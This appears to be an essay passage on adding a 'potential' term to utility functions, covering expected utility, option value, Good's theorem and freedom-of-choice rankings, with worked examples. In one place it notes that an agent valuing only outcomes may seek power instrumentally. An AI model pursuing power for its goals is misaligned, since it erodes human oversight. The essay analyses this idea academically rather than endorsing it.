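# Putting Potential into a Utility Function: Coherence, Failures and the Outcome-Based Alternative

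## Outcomes, lotteries and what "potential" can mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when the results are uncertain. To apply it, one assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. The worth of anything else, such as a gamble, a plan or an open choice, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

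Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers also want to value *potential*, meaning what could still happen or what an agent could still choose, as opposed to what does happen. A student may value having several careers open for its own sake. A doctor with one dose of a scarce drug may think she owes every patient a chance at it, including the patients who will go without. To represent such values, one can add a *potential term* to a utility function, which is an amount added to an agent's utility for having options, chances or reachable futures. Whether this addition is sound depends on what "potential" means and how much of it the ordinary theory already covers.

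### Outcomes and lotteries

An *outcome* is a full description of how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preference. The agent wants them for their own sake, so they have *final value*. Acts have *instrumental value* because she wants them for what they lead to.

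In the entry's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Ending up dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, ending up wet has 0, and ending up dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella makes the first outcome certain, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The calculation includes no utility for the umbrella itself or for the protection it could give on a day that stays dry.

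Leaving the umbrella at home is a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The word is a technical one. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, applies it to any risky option whose probabilities the agent knows, or is content to act as if she knew. For a lottery L that yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

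$$EU(L) = p_1u(o_1) + p_2u(o_2) + \dots$$

An average cannot be higher than the highest number that goes into it, so no lottery over the walker's three outcomes is worth more than 10. Anyone who thinks an open prospect is better than every one of its possible results has therefore either abandoned the formula or left something out of the description of the results.

Utilities must represent more than a ranking of outcomes. If the walker's utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which decision theorists infer from the agent's attitude to lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and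 Cardiff most. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would be 4, and her choices would be the same, because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

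Nothing so far shows that the worth of a lottery should be an average. The best-known argument that it should comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they started from preferences between lotteries, without assuming any utilities, and proved that if those preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Modern textbooks usually give four axioms.

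*Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A ends up with A again, minus the fee.

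*Continuity* requires that, if the agent ranks three lotteries from worst to best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one. This means that nothing is so bad that she would refuse any risk of it, however small. Stefánsson points out that the many people who say they would never risk death for £10 would presumably cross a road to pick up a £10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

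*Independence* is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she must also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, because Cardiff is common to both tosses. Independence allows the worth of a lottery to be a sum with a separate term for each outcome. Critics have probably attacked it more than any other axiom. For a person who feels that losing is worse when winning was almost certain, the terms are not separate, because the value of losing depends on how likely winning was.

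Stefánsson adds the assumption that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities, however those probabilities come about. He thinks people often forget this assumption because it looks harmless. He compares winning £5,000 for three heads in a row with winning £5,000 for drawing the single yellow ball from an urn that also holds seven white ones. Each is a one-in-eight chance, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Even if she enjoys the suspense of the three tosses, that enjoyment cannot affect her preferences between lotteries of money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw this difficulty and conceded that a "specific utility of gambling" leads to contradiction within their framework. Valuing chances as such conflicts with this assumption.

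### What may count as an outcome

The theorem takes a set of outcomes as given, and its axioms put no limit on what an outcome may contain. Outcomes often have to be described in detail. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse to have a single utility, and the proper outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to morals: an agent who objects to her own lying can include "and I lied" in every outcome of her lie. She could likewise include "and I had a choice" or "and everyone had a fair chance". Potential would then be part of the outcome, and she could value it while satisfying every axiom.

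Redescribing outcomes can remove even a plain inconsistency. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the cycle disappears once "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" count as different outcomes. Without some principle about which descriptions are legitimate, the axioms forbid nothing. The entry records two replies. Some theorists hold that certain descriptions are better than others, either because they give a simpler account of the agent's attitudes as a whole or because there are norms about which differences a reasonable person may care about. Others accept that the axioms forbid nothing and treat the theory as a way of measuring beliefs and desires. The second reply may suit a psychologist, but it is little help to someone asking whether it is sound to value potential, since on that reading the theory allows nearly any preference.

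Rich descriptions also cause a problem, most clearly in the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage derived both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, which required her to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Once "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, she has to rank an act that delivers it when the weather is cold. Similarly, if "I win after a draw that I might have lost" is an outcome, she has to rank an act that delivers it in every state of the world, with no possibility of losing.

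Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids this because the agent ranks propositions and only has to rank those she thinks possible. The theory does not require ultimate outcomes. "I still have the choice" is a proposition like any other, and its desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. A proposition still cannot be better than every way it could be true.

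### Final states, histories and rewards

An outcome may be a final state or a whole history, and the difference is large for potential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Homer's story of Ulysses, who must sail past an island of sirens. He can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained. He would then be free to continue home with his dignity intact, but he foresees that the sirens' song will change his preferences and that he will stay on the island for good.

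If only the final state counts, and a final state is just the place where Ulysses ends up, then the humiliating homecoming and the dignified one are equally good. A utility function over histories can rank them differently because it scores the entire sequence of events. Utility over final states is the special case in which nothing before the end makes a difference. The distinction is less sharp if states can include memories or records, because a complete enough record turns any fact about the past into a fact about the present. But whether Ulysses had a choice at the island is primarily a fact about his voyage, and may not be recorded in the fact that he is home in Ithaca. Someone who values options for their own sake will generally need a utility function over histories, or over states that include a record of the past.

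Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, has a related pair of ideas. The designer seldom scores whole histories directly. The program gets a *reward* at each step, and the score of a history is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. The *value function* gives, for each state, the expected total of future reward from there when the agent acts well. In symbols, for a state s,

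$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The maximum is there because the agent picks its best action.

In chess, a position's reward and its value can be far apart. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, with no discounting. A position in which White can force checkmate in three moves carries no reward, but its value for White is 1. Players would say that the position has potential. That value comes entirely from the win at the end, with nothing added to the reward for potential. A designer who also rewarded the program for reaching promising positions would count the same win twice and would, in general, give the program a different goal.

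Decision theorists work backwards through a tree of choices in much the same way. A "sophisticated chooser" first works out what she will actually do at later choice points, then judges her present options accordingly. For example, if Ulysses could count on himself to act at the island as he now thinks best, sailing unrestrained would be the better plan. But he expects to act badly, so he has himself tied to the mast.

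### Senses of "potential"

"Potential" can refer to several quantities that can change independently. One is the size or variety of a *menu*, a set of alternatives from which the agent will choose later. Economists usually judge a menu by its *option value*, the gain in expected utility from being able to choose later rather than committing now. A restaurant menu with forty dishes has no option value for a diner who can't eat any of them.

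A chance of a good result need not involve a choice. For example, someone who holds one of the two tickets in a draw has an even chance of winning the prize and has no decisions left to make.

Other writers use "potential" to mean the best future still reachable. While Ulysses sails unrestrained, he can still reach a dignified homecoming, although he gives it a probability of zero. Potential could also mean the average value of the reachable futures, which requires choosing a weight for each one. Suppose one state can lead to one future worth 100 and ninety-nine worth 0, while another can lead to a hundred futures each worth 50. With equal weights, the first state has a best value of 100 and an average of 1, and the second has 50 for both. This average differs from expected utility, which weights each future by its probability given what the agent will do. An agent able to steer towards the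 future worth 100 can expect 100 from the first state, even though the average is 1.

In reinforcement learning, a *potential function* assigns each state a number chosen by the designer, and the change in that number is added to the reward at each step. Leaving discounting aside, a move from a state numbered 2 to a state numbered 5 adds 3 to the reward, and the move back subtracts 3. A theorem gives conditions under which these additions do not change which behaviour is best. The designer may choose the numbers as a guess at how promising each state is, but she is free to choose any others, such as 1,000 for a maze's dead end, from which the agent can reach nothing good.

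There are four views on how an agent should value potential. The orthodox view is that potential matters only through the outcomes it leads to. Some economists and philosophers hold that options are worth having in themselves, and others that chances matter apart from what they lead to. There are also proposals to have an agent aim at potential when nobody yet knows the right goal. The disagreement is about whether preferences with a potential term are coherent, whether an agent that values its options will ever use them, and whether valuing only outcomes would keep an agent from pursuing power.

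## The view that potential matters only through outcomes

An agent who accepts the orthodox view leaves potential out of her utility function. She can still keep options open, wait for news and make sacrifices for flexibility, because she can work out what each is worth to her from the utilities of outcomes.

### Utility and expected utility

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, that utilities and expected utilities are different types of quantity. He imagines a simple decision-maker choosing whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3.

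This view assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speed and temperature do. Yudkowsky compares utility and expected utility to two data types in a programming language that has no way to convert one into the other.

He uses the distinction against a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. When a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher explains that she valued that choice above the others. But ranking the act highest means only that it had the highest expected utility for her. It doesn't establish what she wanted, which may simply have been for her son to live. A defender of the orthodox view can make the same objection about potential. "This position is full of promise" is a judgement about expected utility, and anyone who then counts the promise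 as one of the good things in the outcome is treating an expected utility as a utility.

Yudkowsky's decision-maker has no instrumental values, because its actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values reappear when it has to plan in steps. If getting into the car usually leads to the supermarket, and the supermarket to chocolate, the planner saves effort by treating "get into the car" as a goal. This shortcut sometimes fails. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wouldn't get into the car by tearing off its door with a steam shovel, and getting into the car is pointless if an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate.

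Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cared only about its number of descendants would still eat, because starving agents leave few descendants. Contrary to what some people think, its designer would not need to add a separate value for eating. Similarly, an agent whose utility function has no term for potential will keep its options open when that helps it get what it wants, and it may seek power for the same reason.

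The argument about types is weaker than it looks, though. It rules out putting expected utilities into the utility function, but "and I had a choice" is part of the description of an outcome, not an expected utility. Jeffrey's theory also doesn't distinguish acts from outcomes by type, since it treats both as propositions. So defenders of the orthodox view have to show that it can account for the worth of options without a separate term.

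### Pricing an option by backward induction

Ulysses judged his plans by first predicting what he would do at the island. The same method, called *backward induction*, can give the value of an option.

Suppose someone has a voucher that she can exchange today for good A, which is worth 6. Tomorrow she will learn whether good B is worth 10 or 0, with equal probability, and she can then exchange the voucher for either good. She discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day, so something worth 10 tomorrow is worth 9 to her now.

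The last choice is tomorrow's. If B turns out to be worth 10, she will take B. If it turns out to be worth nothing, she will take A and get 6. From today's standpoint, waiting is therefore worth

$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6) = 7.2$$

Redeeming the voucher today is worth 6, so being able to choose later adds an option value of 1.2, and the holder should wait.

The calculation assigns utilities only to getting A, getting a good B and getting a worthless B. It assigns none to holding a voucher or having two goods to choose between. The figure of 7.2 is a discounted average over the possible outcomes, so it can change even if the number of options stays the same. If B could be worth only 5 or 0, the holder would take A whatever she learned. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she should redeem the voucher at once. With the original goods and a discount factor of 0.7,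 waiting would be worth 5.6, and again she should take A today.

An outcome-based agent keeps an option as long as it is useful and then uses it. Once the voucher's holder knows what B is worth, she gains nothing by waiting. If B is worth 10, she can have 10 now or the equivalent of 9 by waiting another day. If B is worthless, she can have 6 now or the equivalent of 5.4 by waiting. Either way she redeems the voucher. Only a separate reward for keeping it would give her a reason to wait.

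### Good's theorem

The voucher is worth keeping because its holder will learn something before she chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's maximum expected utility.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs both the puzzle and Good's proof. Suppose a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the figure that uses more evidence. Good answered that a better-informed bettor can expect, given her own beliefs and values, to do at least as well as she would with less evidence.

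Let the agent have several acts to choose from, and let a free experiment have several possible results. For each act j and result k, write f(j,k) for the part of the act's expected utility that comes from the cases where k is the result. An agent who chooses without looking has to pick one act for all results, so the best she can do is to find the act with the highest total, summed over k. An agent who looks can pick a different act for each result. Good's theorem is the inequality

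$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The voucher's numbers show why it holds. Suppose both goods are available today and the holder can immediately learn B's worth for free. Each entry below is a good's worth multiplied by one half, the probability of the news.

| | News that B is worth 10 | News that B is worth 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Take B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
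| Take the better good in each case | 5 | 3 | 8 |

She can expect 8 with the news, but at most 6 without it. The total in the bottom row can never be lower than the other totals, because it adds up the larger entry from each column. It equals the higher of them only if one act is best whatever the news, in which case the news would not affect her decision.

Skyrms begins *The Value of Knowledge* by asking why it is better to know something than nothing, and mentions that knowledge may be an end in itself. Without that assumption, Good explains why an agent who assigns no utility to information itself would still seek it. Backward induction likewise explains why an agent who assigns no utility to options themselves would still keep one.

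The idea is older than Good's paper. Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s in two pages he never published, and Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that someone making a series of bets can expect at least as much in total with more information as with less. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms assumes only that the agent regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning, so that her expected future probabilities equal her current ones.

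Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Good's theorem requires that the information be free and that getting it not spoil what the agent is deciding about. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The agent must also expect to learn properly and to choose well afterwards. For example, a prisoner has no reason to look if he believes that a parasite in his brain is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees.

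The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. In Newcomb's problem, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Suppose she offers to let him look inside the opaque box before he chooses. If he follows evidential decision theory, he foresees that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw. Taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so he refuses to look.

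These exceptions don't support rewarding options for their own sake. In each, an agent does better without an opportunity, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A standing bonus for options would push her towards accepting that opportunity.

### Quasi-option value

Economists found the same structure in irreversible decisions. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley, it can't get it back when botanists later discover that something valuable was there. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and independent work by the economist Claude Henry showed that a planner who ignores this difference will build too readily. The gain from being able to learn before deciding became known as *quasi-option value*, though Henry called it the "irreversibility effect".

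Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as how much more postponing a project is worth to a planner who knows that new information will arrive before the next decision than to one who plans as if it won't. This value can't be negative, since the first planner could always do what the second does.

Waiting is worth 7.2 to a holder who expects the news. A holder who expected none would plan to take A tomorrow, which is worth 5.4 today. The difference, 1.8, is the voucher's quasi-option value. The option value is smaller, at 1.2, because it compares waiting with redeeming the voucher now, and getting A now is worth 0.6 more than getting it a day late. Traeger credits the option value, the net gain from being able to postpone, to the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

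In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and brings in either 4 or 0, at even odds. Building now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. A planner who waits one period learns the payoff first and builds only if it is 4, gaining 3 half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35, so she should wait, even though the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a discount factor below 2/3, she should build at once. Quasi-option value is still positive then, but too small to make up for the delay.

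Authors have described the quantity in slightly different ways. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis calls it the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes it from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the voucher example, the prospect of tomorrow's news raises the value of the holder's best plan from 6 to 7.2. The value of the information in the whole decision is therefore 1.2, not 1.8, because she wouldn't have waited without the news.

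The argument for preservation also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If the only way to learn what a mine would yield is to start digging, the planner learns nothing by waiting, and the prospect of learning may be a reason to begin. An agent who works backwards from outcomes can take this into account, while one with a fixed bonus for leaving land untouched would get the same bonus however the information arrives.

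### Double counting

If the expected utility of waiting already includes the value of the option, adding a term for potential counts that value twice. The voucher holder's expected utility of 7.2 includes the 1.2 that comes from choosing tomorrow, so adding another 1.2 for flexibility overvalues the voucher.

Traeger's project shows how this leads to worse decisions. With a discount factor of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.9 and building now is worth 1, so the planner should build. Waiting without learning would be worth 0.6, so the quasi-option value is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If she adds this 0.3 to the 0.9, waiting appears to be worth 1.2, so she postpones the project and loses 0.1 by her own utilities.

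Double counting would do no harm if she applied it to every option in the same proportion. If she raised the value of each option by a tenth, building would go from 1 to 1.1 and waiting from 0.9 to 0.99, and she would still build. The error comes from counting twice what waiting may lead to but only once what building may lead to. So a term meant to capture what options lead to will either leave an agent's choices unchanged or risk making them worse.

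There are two ways around the objection. First, an agent may be unable to calculate the expected utility. Chess programs can't search to the end of the game, so programmers often have them count the available moves as a sign of how good a position is. This is Yudkowsky's shortcut, and it is harmless as long as the count replaces the calculation and the programmer is ready to drop it when it misleads. Second, the agent may want options for their own sake. The expected utility then omits something the agent values, and adding a term for it doesn't count anything twice. The objection therefore works only against people who justify a potential term by what potential leads to.

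### The option-value debate in cost-benefit analysis

Economists have tried adding a term of this kind. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that a private business may deserve a subsidy for benefits it can't charge for. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace what followed.

Weisbrod imagined a private park with giant sequoias, where the owner charges each visitor the most they would pay. If the revenue doesn't cover the costs, the owner will close the park. But many people who aren't visiting now, including some who never will, would pay something to be able to visit later, and the owner collects nothing from them. Weisbrod thought this "option demand" would be significant where people buy something rarely and unpredictably and where restarting production is very expensive, as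 with hospitals and urban transport. Other economists soon applied the idea to dams. The value of a wild valley would include a sum for keeping the option of visiting it, on top of the value of the expected visits.

Millard Long objected in 1967 that this counted the same benefit twice. A person who might visit the park has an expected *consumer's surplus*, which is how much more a visit would be worth to her than it would cost, averaged over the cases in which she goes and those in which she doesn't. Any sum she would pay for the option reflects that surplus, so Long argued that analysts should count the sum "in place of and not in addition to" the surplus. Cotton Lindsay replied that people would pay extra to avoid uncertainty, as they do when they buy insurance.

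Later writers settled on defining Weisbrod's option value as the *option price* minus the expected consumer's surplus. The option price is the most that someone would pay now, whatever happens later, to keep the good available. If Weisbrod was right, the difference should be positive. In 1971 Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman claimed to prove that it is, for anyone who is averse to risk and unsure whether she will want the good. But their proof depended on comparing a person's utility if she turns out to want the good with her utility if she doesn't, and they assumed that certain of these utilities were equal. Reiling and Anderson call this "a giant leap of faith". In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that without such an assumption the difference can be positive, negative or zero.

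The sign is ambiguous because money may matter more to a person in some circumstances than in others (Graham-Tomasi 1985, *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*). Suppose a woman has an even chance of being well or ill next year. If she is well, a visit to the park will be worth $100 to her, and if she is ill it will be worth nothing. Entry is free, so her expected surplus is $50. But to keep the park open, she must pay a fixed sum P whether she is well or ill.

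Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to her when she is well and 3 when she is ill, because she will then need to pay for care. The park raises her expected utility by 0.5 × 100 = 50 units. Paying P dollars in either case lowers it by 0.5 × P + 0.5 × 3P = 2P units, so the most she will pay is $25. Weisbrod's option value is then $25 − $50 = −$25. If a dollar is instead worth 3 units when she is well and 1 when she is ill, the park gives her 150 units, she will pay up to $75, and the option value is $25. If a dollar is worth the same in both cases, the option value is zero.

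All three versions of the woman maximise expected utility, and none gives any utility to having an option. The $50 already includes the value of being able to decide later whether to visit, since she goes only if she is well. Weisbrod's successors were measuring a gap between two ways of putting the park's benefit into money. An analyst who always added a positive amount for options would move further from the right figure for the woman who fears illness.

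Economists then looked for cases in which the sign of option value is definite. In 1982 Richard Bishop considered a person who is certain to want the good and unsure only whether it will be available. If payment guarantees the supply, the option value is positive, just as a cautious person will pay more than the average loss to insure a house. But Freeman showed in 1985 that the sign is again ambiguous for the other kinds of uncertain supply. Daniel Graham had looked instead at how people pay, in 1981. If they could buy contracts that pay out only in specified circumstances, expected surplus would be a proper measure of the benefit. The woman who fears illness could then arrange to pay for the park only if she stays well.

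Weisbrod's own example had a further problem, as Krashinsky (1987) argues. If an owner can charge every visitor the full worth of a visit, visitors get no surplus, so nobody would pay for an option to buy on those terms. Krashinsky still thinks Weisbrod had found an important phenomenon, since real owners can't set such prices and have trouble collecting from people who benefit without paying.

Quasi-option value differs from Weisbrod's option value, which depends on the agent's attitude to risk and does not require an irreversible decision that new information could inform. Quasi-option value does require such a decision, and it arises even for a risk-neutral planner. The difference matters for public projects because Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a risk spread over a whole population is negligible for each member, so governments should generally ignore it. Weisbrod's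 premium would then vanish, while quasi-option value would remain. Schmalensee replied that the benefits of a public project often go to a small part of the population, for whom the risk is still substantial.

Graham-Tomasi concludes that where people can't insure themselves in this way or settle up afterwards, the option price is the correct measure of a project's benefit to a person, and expected surplus is useful mainly because it is cheaper to estimate. Either measure gives a single figure for the benefit, and Long was right that analysts shouldn't add the two together. This debate is a weaker objection to someone who wants the choice itself, since the economists' models gave utility only to money and to using the good. Reiling and Anderson mention people who value a wild place they will never visit, but treat this as a separate "existence demand" for the place itself, not for the option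 of going there.

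## The view that options are worth having in themselves

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objects that the standard theory of the consumer, like the models of Weisbrod's park, gives no value to the freedom to choose. Economists describe a shopper by her budget set, all the bundles of goods she can afford, and value the set by the bundle she picks. If every other bundle became unaffordable, she would still buy the same one, so the standard theory counts her as just as well off. Sen thinks she may have lost something, because if freedom is valuable in itself, a budget set can be worth more than the best bundle in it.

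### Fasting and starving

Sen compares two people who eat nothing, one who has food and is fasting and another who has none and is starving. Anyone judging how well their lives are going would want to tell them apart. The person who is fasting may prefer fasting to eating normally, but not want to go hungry without the option of a meal. If his food disappears, he still eats nothing, but he can no longer fast, so he has lost something of value by losing an option he was not going to take.

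Sen suggests two ways to represent this loss. One is to treat choosing as an activity that people value, alongside eating or moving about. The other is to describe what a person does more finely. Choosing x from a menu S (written x/S) then differs from choosing x from a smaller menu T (written x/T). Fasting, for example, is eating nothing when a meal is available. On this description the menu is again worth exactly as much as what the person picks from it, because the alternatives are now part of what he picks. Sen regards the difference between the two methods as largely formal.

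Either method conflicts with Property α, a standard test of rational choice, which requires that someone who picks x from a menu still pick x after other items are removed. Sen imagines preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper and to reading none. If the government banned all the others, he might try to read one of them anyway, and if he couldn't get one, he might read no newspaper at all. He would then have violated Property α for an understandable reason. Describing his choices as x/S removes the violation, but, as usual when outcomes are redescribed, no pattern of choices could then fail the test.

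Sen's fasting example is weaker evidence for the value of options in general than it may appear. The person who fasts needs one particular alternative, a meal he would otherwise want, because without it he has nothing to give up. Other options, such as inedible food or a choice of napkins, would add nothing to his fast. The example therefore shows that an unchosen option can affect the worth of the chosen one, but not that options are good in themselves or that more of them are better.

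### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All one-item menus offer the same freedom, since nobody can choose between fewer than two things.
- Two different items offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus leaves their order unchanged.

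The last of these conditions resembles the independence axiom for lotteries. If the ranking is transitive, the three together imply that a menu with more items always offers more freedom and that menus of the same size offer equal freedom.

To see why, consider a traveller who might go by train, bus, red car or blue car. The train alone ties with the blue car alone, because neither gives her a choice. Adding the red car to both menus preserves the tie, so {train, red car} offers the same freedom as {blue car, red car}. By the same reasoning, replacing any item in a two-item menu leaves its rank unchanged. Two replacements are enough to turn any such menu into any other, so all two-item menus tie.

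The menu {bus, red car} offers more freedom than {bus}. Adding the train to both preserves that ranking, so {train, bus, red car} offers more freedom than {train, bus}. Since all two-item menus tie, this three-item menu ranks above every one of them. It also ties with every other three-item menu, because the traveller can again replace items one at a time. Repeating these steps extends the ranking to menus of any size.

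Pattanaik and Xu call this counting rule a "naive principle" and suspect that at least one of their axioms needs changing. The first step already implies, oddly, that a traveller who can choose only the colour of her car has as much freedom as one who can choose between a car and the train. By the same rule, a dealer with identical cars could double his customers' freedom by painting half of them another colour. The axioms also leave out people's preferences, so a restaurant with forty inedible dishes offers more freedom than one with three good ones. *Empowerment*, a measure that some AI researchers use as a goal for machines, is similar. In simple settings, it counts the states an agent can reach.

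A defender of counting could say that it only measures how much freedom there is. Sen distinguishes this from how much freedom matters to a person's well-being and how much it should weigh in judging what is good for society. But anyone who puts a potential term into a utility function has to say how much it matters. Suppose a menu is worth the utility of its best item plus 1 for each further item. A good dinner worth 10 with no alternatives then scores lower than a mediocre one worth 5 with six inedible alternatives, since 5 + 6 = 11. The count could instead only break ties between menus whose best items are equally good. Sen's shopper would then lose something when her budget set shrank, and nobody would accept a worse dinner for more options. But the tie-breaker would still favour the dealer with two colours of paint.

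### Quality and diversity

Sen replied to the theorem in 1991 that one can't judge a person's freedom without considering what she values. Three options she finds dreadful give her less freedom than three she finds excellent.

In *Freedom, Opportunity, and Well-Being*, Foster sorts the methods for ranking menus by the preferences they use. With no preferences, one counts the options. With a single preference, one ranks each menu by its best item, as the orthodox view does. With several preferences, a menu offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best item is at least as good according to every preference. Adding a blue car to a red one then adds nothing if none of the preferences distinguishes between colours, but adding a train does if one of the preferences is for reading on the way. This method leaves many menus unranked. If some of the preferences favour trains and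 others favour cars, a traveller who can only take the train has neither more nor less effective freedom than one who can only drive.

The several preferences could be those the agent herself may have later, but then the options are valuable for what she will do with them, not in themselves. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu, who had proved the counting theorem, suggested using the preferences that a reasonable person might have in her situation. On that approach, an option adds freedom only if a reasonable person might choose it. A lifelong vegetarian therefore gains some freedom when a restaurant adds steak to its menu, although she will never order it, but she would gain none from an inedible dish.

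Clemens Puppe proposed a weaker requirement in 1996. Every menu must contain at least one essential option, meaning an option whose removal would make the menu worse. Many trivial options can then add no value. But exact duplicates can violate even this requirement. If a traveller has two identical cars and no other transport, she can lose either one without being worse off, so neither is essential.

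Klaus Nehring and Puppe later proposed measuring the diversity of a menu by its attributes. Each attribute has a weight, and a menu's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its items has. Suppose being a car has a weight of 4, being red and being blue 0.5 each, and being a train 4.5. The train, the red car and the blue car then each score 4.5 alone, as Pattanaik and Xu's treatment of one-item menus requires. But {train, red car} scores 9 and {blue car, red car} only 5, because the second car adds only its colour. Adding the red car to {train} and {blue car} has broken the tie between them, so this measure violates the axiom that led to counting.

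Attributes that nobody has reason to want can have a weight of zero, so diversity can take some account of quality. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a particular potential term is only as well justified as its weights. Sher (2018), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, includes both kinds of value, with an instrumental component that depends on preferences and an intrinsic one that doesn't. He extends the diversity measure to menus of lotteries, which he needs when many people want to keep their options open at once, and finds that freedom and efficiency can conflict.

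### Kreps's theorem

Eight years before Sen's lecture, the economist David Kreps (1979) explained in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* why someone might value a menu above its best item. She may not know what she will want, so his explanation doesn't give options any final value.

Kreps considered a person who ranks menus today and will choose an item from one of them later. He assumed that the ranking is complete and transitive and that removing items never improves a menu. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to any larger menu that contains the first makes no difference either. For example, if fish adds nothing to a menu with only steak, it adds nothing to a menu of steak and pasta.

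For a finite number of items, Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a list of possible future tastes that would produce it. If U(x,s) is the utility of item x to someone with taste s, the value of menu A is

$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} U(x,s)$$

To calculate a menu's value, one finds the best item on it for each taste and adds up the utilities of those items. Suppose Anna is booking a restaurant for next week and doesn't know whether she will want meat or fish.

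| | In the mood for meat | In the mood for fish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Fish only | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Steak and fish | 5 | 4 | 9 |

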